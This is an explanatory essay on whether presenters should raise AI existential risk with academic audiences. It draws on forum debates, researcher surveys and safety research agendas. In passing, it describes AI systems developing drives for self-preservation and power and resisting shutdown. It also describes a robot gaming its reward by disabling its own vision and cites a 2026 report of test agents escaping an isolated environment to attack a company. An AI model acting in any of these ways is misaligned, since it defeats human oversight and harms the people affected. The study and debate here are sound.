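# Whether to raise existential risk when presenting AI safety to academics

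## What is the choice, and why is it hard with academics?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A large part of the field grew out of the worry that future systems, much more capable than people, could escape human control and cause human extinction. A risk of extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is called an existential risk. Much of the field's daily work looks more ordinary, such as studying why a system fails on unfamiliar data, how it works internally, and whether it pursues the aim its developers gave it. Anyone who presents AI safety to academics therefore has to decide whether and when to raise existential risk. People who want academics to take the field seriously disagree about this.

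Their disagreement appeared in a short exchange in October 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum where many people who worry about advanced AI publish and debate. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) described between 100 and 200 conversations he had as a student in Tübingen, Germany, mostly with doctoral students. He advised readers to start with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing inside a model, and work from there. In his experience, academics were less likely to take him seriously when he started with existential risk.

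Hobbhahn had complained that academics often took AI safety to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. A commenter, harfe, objected that some of those misunderstandings will probably persist if presenters avoid existential risk. Harfe added that a name such as "AGI safety", after artificial general intelligence, would also describe the field more honestly. Hobbhahn replied that the name mattered less than the arguments. He said he had never told anyone to avoid existential risk altogether, only not to start with it, and that many of his conversations reached the topic after half an hour of back and forth.

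The objection had some basis in the post, though, because Hobbhahn had also written that he found it easier not to talk about existential risk "unless people actively asked me to". Unlike a speaker who only postpones the subject, one who waits for a question may never reach it, and the listeners who know least about the field are probably the least likely to ask.

Tone is a separate matter from timing. Another commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked whether that counted as alarmism. Hobbhahn replied by contrasting two ways of raising extinction. A speaker can say that there are plausible arguments for the risk and that even experts are very unsure, or can say "We're all gonna die".

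### What the words mean

Most of the academics in this dispute are researchers in machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data. They and their visitors often use the same words differently. Some people use "AI safety" to mean preventing all harm from AI, including unfair decisions and car crashes, while others mean mainly preventing a loss of control over very capable systems. A listener thinking of the broad meaning can agree warmly with a speaker who intends the narrow one, without either noticing that they mean different things.

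Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for the field, describes it as "steering ML systems", which an ML researcher can accept without holding any view about extinction.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, asked about "human-level AI" and set a demanding standard for it, requiring that the system do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human.

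A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, though not necessarily extinction. Readers of a poster about catastrophic outcomes therefore have to guess whether these include extinction.

Presenters are trying to protect both their credibility and the completeness of their presentation. Credibility is the audience's willingness to treat the speaker as competent and honest and to keep listening. Completeness is how fully the presentation conveys the concerns that motivate the speaker or the field.

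### Three ways to open the same talk

Suppose the topic is interpretability, the study of how a neural network's inner workings produce its outputs. A neural network is a program that learns from data by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, and its developers cannot tell why it gave a particular answer just by looking at those numbers.

A risk-first presentation opens with existential risk and derives the research problems from it. It might begin:

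> Advanced AI could cause human extinction if it pursues goals we did not choose and cannot correct. Interpretability might let us find such goals inside a network before the system acts on them.

A technical-first presentation opens with a problem in existing or near-term systems and raises existential risk later:

> We can measure how often a language model gets the right answer, but we usually cannot explain how it got there. I will start with one small network and end by asking what the same gap would mean in a system far more capable than any we have.

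Omission means that the speaker never raises existential risk unless the audience asks:

> We can measure how often a language model gets the right answer, but we usually cannot explain how it got there. Better interpretability would help engineers find faults before a hospital or a bank relies on the model.

A talk that presents the technical work before existential risk starts the same way as one that omits the risk. A listener who leaves after five minutes hears the same thing in both, and many conversations at poster sessions last no longer than that. Whenever a speaker who starts with the technical work runs out of time, the risk goes unmentioned.

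*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* comes close to a real case of omission. In the abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues motivate the work by the growing size of ML systems, their new capabilities and their use in high-stakes settings. The four problems they list are withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems, and reducing hazards in deployment. In a post from a later series on what he called pragmatic AI safety, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had written the paper for academics, and that he thought many of them would not welcome a thorough discussion of existential risk. The post then covered many of the same research areas in terms of existential risk, for readers who already cared about it. An academic who read only the paper would not have learned how much the danger of extinction mattered to Hendrycks.

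### Why academics are a special audience

Few academics change their research because of one conversation. Hobbhahn found that even people who agreed AI safety was a very big problem and knew they could contribute rarely did anything differently afterwards. He gave up trying to convert them and settled for explaining why some people work on the subject.

Hobbhahn still thought academics' opinions mattered, because they teach the next generation, review papers, help decide who gets funding and set many research agendas. In machine learning, the most important papers appear at a handful of conferences, where anonymous reviewers decide what gets in. Doctoral students mostly work on their supervisor's topics, and the supervisor mostly works on topics that have grants. A professor who thinks of AI safety as science fiction can therefore keep a dozen students from working on it without ever arguing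 against it. Hobbhahn also expected that academics who had once taken a speaker seriously would be less likely to see the field as crazy when they next came across it.

Academics also know things that AI safety researchers need. Many already work on interpretability and on robustness, the ability of a system to keep working under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Hobbhahn's conversations with academics gave him papers he hadn't known about, advice about which methods work in practice, and corrections to his own reasoning. He concluded that safety researchers sometimes reinvent what academics have already published. Academics have made the same complaint. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, were frustrated that newcomers to interpretability rediscovered existing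 methods and did not engage with mainstream academic venues. A speaker who loses an academic audience loses reviewers and some of the people best able to find mistakes in the work.

### Why the subject carried a penalty

The fullest explanations of academic reticence date from 2022, before chatbots made AI an everyday topic, and they describe the culture of that time.

Part of the explanation is the history of AI. More than once in the twentieth century, researchers promised machines with human-like intelligence, failed to deliver them, and lost much of their funding and reputation in slumps known as "AI winters". Researchers learned from these to avoid talk of AGI, much as repeated missed promises have made people wary of forecasts about nuclear fusion. Physicists can speculate about remote and extreme conditions without embarrassment, but in 2022 an ML researcher who did something similar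 risked being told it was "not serious" or "science fiction". Companies were somewhat more tolerant than universities. Hobbhahn found senior academics the most dismissive of the people he met. He thought this might be partly because they had watched several waves of hype pass and had seen AI systems fall short of what their builders promised, but he had spoken to only a handful of professors and warned against reading much into it.

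Researchers have a more respectable reason to distrust claims that nobody can test, which is that machine learning advances by measurement. A researcher starting on a new problem first defines a metric or a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) so that everyone can see whose method does better. Theory has been a poor guide to which methods will work, so researchers have learned to trust experiments over arguments. There is no benchmark for the claim that a future system might cause extinction, and nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet, so an ML researcher can reject the claim out of the same habits that lead to good work elsewhere.

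The pressure to publish also makes it risky for academics to take up safety research. Around 2022, a typical doctoral student at a leading American university led about two papers at top conferences in five or six years, so a side project that didn't lead to a publication was a serious setback. The academics Hobbhahn met knew that colleagues often saw safety research as "not serious" or "too abstract", and that working on it could hurt their careers. By one hand count, only about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main ML conferences, were about safety.

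Much of the writing on existential risk also appeared outside the channels academics trust. Hobbhahn noticed that doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore blog posts but would take a paper seriously, even if it had not passed peer review. Yet the concern about AI and extinction owed much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote mostly online. People who shared his concern gathered on the forum LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal quoted in Transformer, wrote that some of the forum's claims led established researchers to place its members at the peak of "mount stupid", the point where people know little but feel sure they are right.

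Raising the subject could also hurt a person's standing with colleagues. A former researcher at the AI laboratory of a large technology company recalled in 2022 that mentioning AGI safety at work was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting because they already had a hard problem to work on and did not want another. They found it rude because it implied that work they cared about was harmful for reasons they had never considered their responsibility. It was also low-status, because it associated the speaker with people on the internet who were seen as worrying about imaginary machines while real people suffered. Safety was acceptable to discuss when it served the team's own project, as with robustness in medical decisions. This is one person's memory of one company, and universities may have been milder or harsher.

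The same researcher concluded from this that engineers and scientists mostly learn which ethical problems are theirs from what their community rewards and punishes, and seldom from argument. On this view, that is how fairness became a recognised duty of ML researchers. If this is right, a better explanation of existential risk will by itself do little to make academics see the problem as theirs, wherever it comes in the talk, but visible support from respected colleagues will help a lot.

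In 2022, some safety advocates argued for speaking bluntly. They said ML researchers want AI to sound powerful so that their work seems important, but also modest so that they seem sober. Many avoid this conflict by changing the subject, disputing the word "AGI", or putting its large effects off to an unspecified "someday". Those who start to worry keep quiet for fear of looking strange. The advocates thought cautious speakers made this worse by signalling that the subject was risky to discuss. They pointed to 2014, when a careful article by the physicist Stephen Hawking made little difference, but Elon Musk's remark that AI was like "summoning the demon" got people talking.

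Critics of this argument noted that Musk was reacting to *Superintelligence*, a long and heavily hedged book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, so the episode could equally show the value of academic writing. The advocates conceded that the book was extremely important but said that its ideas were about as strange as anything in the field, despite the academic tone. The two sides also disagreed about whether the case for the risk was clear enough. Advocates saw an overwhelming number of good introductions, but one reader who had worked through most of them found many old, long or vague, with too many steps taken on trust. Bluntness helps much less if researchers have looked at the argument and found gaps in it than if they are silent out of embarrassment.

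Some of this has changed. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and researchers focused on existential risk more broadly, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in the field, grew about twentyfold in three years. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field. The remarks and the figure concern interest in safety research, and professors can still dislike talk of extinction even when their department is full of students who want to study interpretability. The stigma has survived in Silicon Valley, where "doomer"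 has become the lowest-status label, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview, though the same may not be true in universities.

### Engineering and philosophy

The social difficulty reflects a deeper disagreement over what counts as a good reason to worry. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley ML researcher who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, described it in *More Is Different for AI*, his 2022 series of posts on how to think about risks from future systems. People who take what he called the engineering approach look at existing or past systems for faults that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to grow. People who take the philosophy approach reason about the limit of very advanced systems, often with thought experiments that no present system could act out. The best known is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to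 make paperclips, which it pursues at the expense of everything else.

Engineers and philosophers can agree that a problem matters but disagree about how serious it is. Both think misaligned objectives are important, engineers because of cases such as Facebook's recommender system and philosophers because of conceptual arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. Philosophers are also more confident about this, and think the problem could threaten humanity's existence. Both groups worry about systems that meet situations unlike their training data. But philosophers expect more data to fix most of the failures that engineers study, such as those of self-driving cars, and are more concerned with situations where humans could not supply the right data even in principle. Steinhardt found that strong adherents of the engineering approach saw philosophy as confused and ungrounded, while strong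 adherents of the philosophical approach saw most engineering work as irrelevant to long-term safety.

Steinhardt's impression was that the typical ML researcher had roughly 0% sympathy for the philosophy approach. His own view was less one-sided. He argued that ML systems had repeatedly changed in kind as developers made them larger, so anyone who extrapolates from that record should expect future systems to fail in ways that present ones do not. Thought experiments are one of the few tools for imagining such failures, so an engineer who takes the engineering approach seriously ends up giving thought experiments real weight. Steinhardt also thought that philosophers underrated what experiments on present systems can reveal about later ones, and that neither approach was satisfactory. Readers of *More Is Different for AI* questioned where he had drawn the line between the two, and one asked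 whether thought experiments belonged to engineering, philosophy or a third category.

The distinction helps explain why the order of a talk matters so much with this audience. A speaker who opens with existential risk asks ML researchers to begin with the kind of reasoning they trust least. A speaker who opens with technical problems begins with the kind they use every day, but must eventually move from examples like a model misreading a photograph to a system escaping human control, which nobody can yet test. A speaker who omits existential risk doesn't have to ask the audience to make that move.

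## How do AI researchers regard existential risk?

Academics' reactions to a talk that mentions extinction depend partly on what they already believe about the risk. In most surveys on the subject since 2016, at least half of the researchers gave a probability of 5% or more to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Yet when a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk.

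### How likely researchers think it is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest-running survey. It has conducted four rounds with researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of six venues, including the ML conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

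Respondents to the survey gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts had asked the same question in October 2023, in the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 1,321 people who answered it then gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

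Earlier rounds used a slightly different question, about the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median answer of 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Between those rounds, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers who had presented at NeurIPS or ICML. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), describes the respondents as optimistic about what AI would do for humanity and reports a median answer of 2% to a similar question.

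| Survey | Year of answers | Respondents to the whole survey | Outcome in question | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 296 | Similar to 2016 | 2% |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
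| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% |

The doubling between 2023 and 2024 probably overstates how far opinion moved. People who estimate something this uncertain tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Across the three wordings that AI Impacts used in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean rose by about two percentage points. It is well above the median in both years because a minority gives very high estimates. In 2024, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

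The same researchers changed their minds much more about when powerful AI will arrive. AI Impacts asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined estimate was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 a year later and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The median probability of disaster was 5% in both of those years, though the two figures come from differently worded questions.

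These estimates are tentative. In 2024, the 50% date for full automation was 2042 when AI Impacts asked about every task and 2098 when it asked about every occupation. The questions differ, but hardly by enough to explain a 56-year gap, which AI Impacts could not fully account for. If wording can shift a technology forecast that much, a researcher's 5% or 10% for extinction is best read as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 survey made the related point that quick answers to a questionnaire are no substitute for careful risk analysis.

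The survey results are still useful to someone preparing a talk. An ML researcher who calls extinction from AI science fiction may hold a view common in their department, but the surveys give little reason to think it is typical of the field.

### What worries researchers more

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, examines whether a public debate full of extreme promises and threats reflects what researchers think. According to Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, they asked people in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Without being prompted, 3% named existential risk.

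The team's survey had 4,260 respondents, 71% of them with PhDs, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). They answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before replying. The sample is large, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on survey methods gives the survey's response rate as only 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

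The 3% and the 10% are compatible. A person can think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe this century and still name deepfakes when asked about their worries, because deepfakes are already here. The 2024 AI Impacts survey found the same ordering within its own sample. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern that AI could make false information easier to spread, and 77% had the same level of concern about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario closest to what most safety researchers fear.

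A speaker who opens with extinction is therefore likely to face people who give it some probability but rank several other problems above it. They may object more to the choice of topic than to the claim that AI could cause extinction.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also supported safety research much more than slowing AI down. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more or much more safety research. When asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one, 29% the present pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. A talk about extinction that sounds to the audience like a call to stop their work will lose some people who would have welcomed a talk about safety research.

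Opinion may have changed since then. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Both large surveys took place before this. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI and ML papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Asked whether an AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and only 7.8% not at all plausible. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers lay in how people would use it.

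Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and "plausible" is much weaker than "likely". The poll suggests that academics in late 2026 will not be surprised to hear about loss of control, but it can't show how much their views have changed, because Cybernews did not repeat the earlier questions.

### Concerned, but sceptical of the claims

These surveys record what researchers expect and fear, but reveal little about why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind the estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students. The sample was 111 people, a response rate of roughly 10%. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety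 researchers, most of whom Field knew through a fellowship programme in Cambridge that funded the study.

The respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers commonly raised in interviews with Vael Gates in 2022. In the survey, AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

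Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78%). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 20% of the sample must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, since only 23% did not agree with the first statement.

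The two statements are consistent. The first concerns a professional duty, while the second compares the danger with what other people say about it. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% and keeps hearing 50% can say both that colleagues should take it seriously and that it is overstated.

A catastrophe also doesn't have to involve AGI. When Field asked about the top misconception concerning catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society", such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Other experts use the word just as broadly. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study by MIT FutureTech, a research group, in which 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society judged 24 kinds of risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than $100 billion in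 losses, a million deaths, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, and gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing one by 2030. Someone with these cases in mind could be very concerned about catastrophic risk without having thought about extinction.

Field's correlations fit this explanation. Respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were somewhat less likely to say that researchers should be concerned, but the correlation was only -0.24, so the two answers shared about 6% of their variation (the correlation squared).

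The differences between academics and safety researchers are more useful to a speaker than the overall percentages. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, academics averaged 3.95 and safety researchers 4.71 on whether researchers should be concerned. On whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 3.27 and 1.57. The exact values mean little because there were only ten safety researchers, but the second gap is more than twice the first. An academic audience will probably accept that catastrophic risk is a proper subject for researchers, but is much less likely to accept that the people who talk about it describe its size correctly.

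Field also found that beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that the risks were overstated, and that we could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and power. If a speaker says that an AI will resist being shut down, the second group would consider this an obvious possibility, while the first would think the speaker was mistakenly attributing goals to a tool.

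### Does unfamiliarity explain the scepticism?

Field thought that much of the scepticism might come from not knowing the arguments, and asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. The most important is instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system reason to seek survival and resources. A system whose goal is to prove a theorem can't do so if somebody switches it off, and it could search faster with more computers. The same applies if the goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips, so nobody has to build in a desire to survive. Many arguments for existential risk depend on this idea because it explains how a system with a harmless-sounding goal could come into conflict with people.

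The other three were the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed).

| Concept | All: never heard of it, or only heard of it | Academics: never heard of it, or only heard of it | All: know it fairly well or well |
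|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |

Field's abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It mistakenly says that only 21% "had heard of" the concept, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share could be higher, because the remaining 63% covers both people who had never heard of the concept and any who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

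Researchers can also know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. That is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although the statement leaves out the reason. Specialist terms are often unfamiliar in ML anyway. For example, 44% of the academics knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model. A presenter can probably explain the idea in two sentences and leave out the name.

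People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was -0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The correlation with believing that researchers should be concerned was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. The strongest correlation was -0.30, with people who knew the concept better being less likely to believe that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Similarly, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well believed we can always do this, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity seems to be linked more to doubts about easy technical fixes than to a sense that the problem is important.

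Field concluded that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but other explanations fit the data at least as well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern could lead to familiarity. Safety researchers might also account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern, because Field pooled them with everyone else, and they knew the concepts best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. Testing Field's explanation would require teaching the concepts to some researchers and not to others, and the short readings that Field tried produced no clear change in opinion.

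### Which academics the surveys miss

Averages for the whole field are a poor guide to a particular academic audience, partly because views may vary with seniority. Hobbhahn found professors more dismissive than doctoral students, though he had met few professors. Critics of the 2023 AI Impacts survey suggested in Scientific American that junior researchers may be more likely to respond. If both are right, the averages overstate how concerned professors are. Grace's team checked for this sort of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out that, within each group, people who found the subject silly ignored the invitation. The academics in Field's survey had a median of about five years' experience in ML, so their answers are a better guide to the views of postdocs than to those of heads of department.

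Subfield matters too, because AI Impacts found its respondents through six general AI and ML venues. Researchers who specialize in language, computer vision, robotics or fairness have their own leading conferences, and the survey reached them only if they had also published at one of those six. It probably also underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, since those companies now publish less at these venues. Field's comparison by profession included only 18 people from industry, too few to make up for this. They were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27.

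O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in dozens of countries, but a speaker in Seoul or São Paulo can infer very little about the local department from the worldwide figure of 3%. All of these surveys targeted people who work on AI. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and biologists also attend talks on AI safety, sit on university committees and review grants, and an estimate from NeurIPS authors is no evidence of what they think.

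Polling the people who come to a talk doesn't solve the problem. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers. The mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023, and the median was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The event was open to the public and took place more than two years later, so the two groups differ in several ways. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the high estimates, since people who choose to attend a talk on existential risk mostly take it seriously already.

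## How have papers and open letters for academics handled existential risk?

Most talks leave no record, but research agendas and open letters show how people worried about advanced AI have described the danger to academics since 2015. The early documents described it in terms of pitfalls and accidents. In 2023, some of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

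### Pitfalls and accidents

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on making AI beneficial, published an open letter about gaining the benefits of AI while avoiding "potential pitfalls". More than 8,000 people signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave examples of the research the letter recommended. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, was the institute's president.

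"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" starts with problems that computer scientists would recognise, such as unemployment, liability for self-driving car crashes, autonomous weapons and privacy. The technical part has four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (making sure the specification is right), security (keeping attackers out) and control (making sure people can still correct a system once it is running). The second half of the article covers the same four headings for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks.

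This repetition introduces stranger problems gradually. In the short-term half, control covers cases like a self-driving car handing the wheel back to its driver. In the long-term half, control is difficult because of instrumental convergence, which would give a system a reason to avoid being switched off. Readers reach this argument only after several pages on cars, jobs and software bugs.

Russell and colleagues quote others for the article's most alarming ideas and include a reason to doubt them. They come closest to mentioning extinction near the end, where they quote a Stanford research programme on superintelligent systems that "would threaten humanity". Just before that, they quote a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers who were mostly sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself until it far surpasses people.

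Russell and colleagues also asked readers to accept only a small chance that such systems would be built. They argued that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance in the foreseeable future is negligible. As an example, they noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that even a small chance justifies a modest amount of research, just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire.

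Despite this cautious approach, some critics called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a label Russell and colleagues rejected in their conclusion. The 8,000 signatures are weak evidence of concern about loss of control, because people who cared only about privacy or self-driving cars could just as easily have signed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) deliberately set existential risk aside. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, presented safety as the prevention of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their introduction mentions superintelligent systems with badly specified goals only to explain why the paper would not dwell on them. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that raising them can lead to speculation that lacks precision,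 as some critics had already complained.

The main example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It might also try mopping near an electrical outlet to find out what happens. For each kind of problem, the paper suggests experiments that researchers could run with the methods of the time, such as training a speech recogniser to detect when an unfamiliar accent has made it unreliable.

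The robot's mistakes are the same kinds that the standard arguments for existential risk describe. In both, a system pursues the goal it was given, ignores whatever its designers forgot to mention, or tampers with the measure of its own success. A reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have noticed the similarity, while other readers could take the paper as ordinary engineering. Amodei and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that the risk of "larger accidents" was harder to gauge but worth preparing for, and that they expected their work to help with both short-term and long-term risks. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported one of the researchers.

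Academics took up the paper's categories and were still using them eight years later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls them a "commonly cited taxonomy" and matches three of the problems with real cases to identify what the original descriptions had missed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses them to introduce AI safety, along with the four problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The approach gave researchers a shared list of problems, but citations don't show whether it made any of them more concerned about extinction.

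### Naming existential safety

By 2020, technical agendas usually held back from discussing existential risk. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) said they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They reviewed five earlier agendas, including those of 2015 and 2016, and found no direct discussion of it in any. Even *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a 2014 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, referred only to "catastrophic damage".

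Critch and Krueger offered four reasons for the silence:

- Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that it is a hard goal for any single researcher to pursue.
- Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their inventions might do.
- Most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which make more concrete examples.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

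They saw the third as an advantage, because it gives people with different worries a reason to work together.

Their own report names human extinction in its opening pages. They chose extinction over catastrophes in general because it is a relatively definite outcome and almost everyone agrees it would be bad. An online comment that appears to be Critch's explains the title more bluntly, calling "AI safety" a euphemism, or even a dog whistle (a term whose full meaning only insiders understand). It adds that most people can understand and support existential safety without joining a movement such as effective altruism or accepting longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions.

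Critch and Krueger nevertheless agreed with Amodei and colleagues that a discussion of accidents doesn't need extreme scenarios. They thought "AI safety" should cover safety problems of every size, so research on extinction needed its own name. On this view, a paper about cleaning robots can honestly be called AI safety research, but an author whose subject is extinction should say so.

ARCHES focuses on "prepotent" AI, meaning a system that could cause humanity to lose control irreversibly. A system could be prepotent without being as intelligent as a person in every respect. Critch and Krueger discuss 29 research directions, describing for each a scenario in which it might help people survive and some ways it might backfire. Interpretability, for example, could let developers check before releasing a system whether it is prepotent and whether its goals are compatible with human survival.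 It could also be useful after release, because such systems may act too quickly for people to supervise every decision.

ARCHES also treats bad public discussion as a danger in itself. If people raise too many false alarms about existential safety, others will stop listening, and associating the topic with science fiction or party politics could do similar damage. But Critch and Krueger cite an argument that climate scientists understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. They wanted somebody to check whether AI researchers felt comfortable expressing their views honestly to one another and the public.

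Critch and Krueger were writing mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, so their paper doesn't show how sceptics respond to talk of extinction. They said that AI systems in use at the time posed no existential risk, and that making the case for the danger was not their main goal.

The next year, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues returned to the older style, for an academic readership that Hendrycks expected to be unreceptive. They defined ML safety research as work to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", the latter being risks of rare but severe events. Their cautionary examples are accidents like Chernobyl and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. They spend only part of one sentence on the possibility that a system might seek power or try to preserve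 itself. They describe ARCHES as a commentary on research directions that also considers safety with multiple stakeholders, and only the bibliography shows that its subject was human existential safety.

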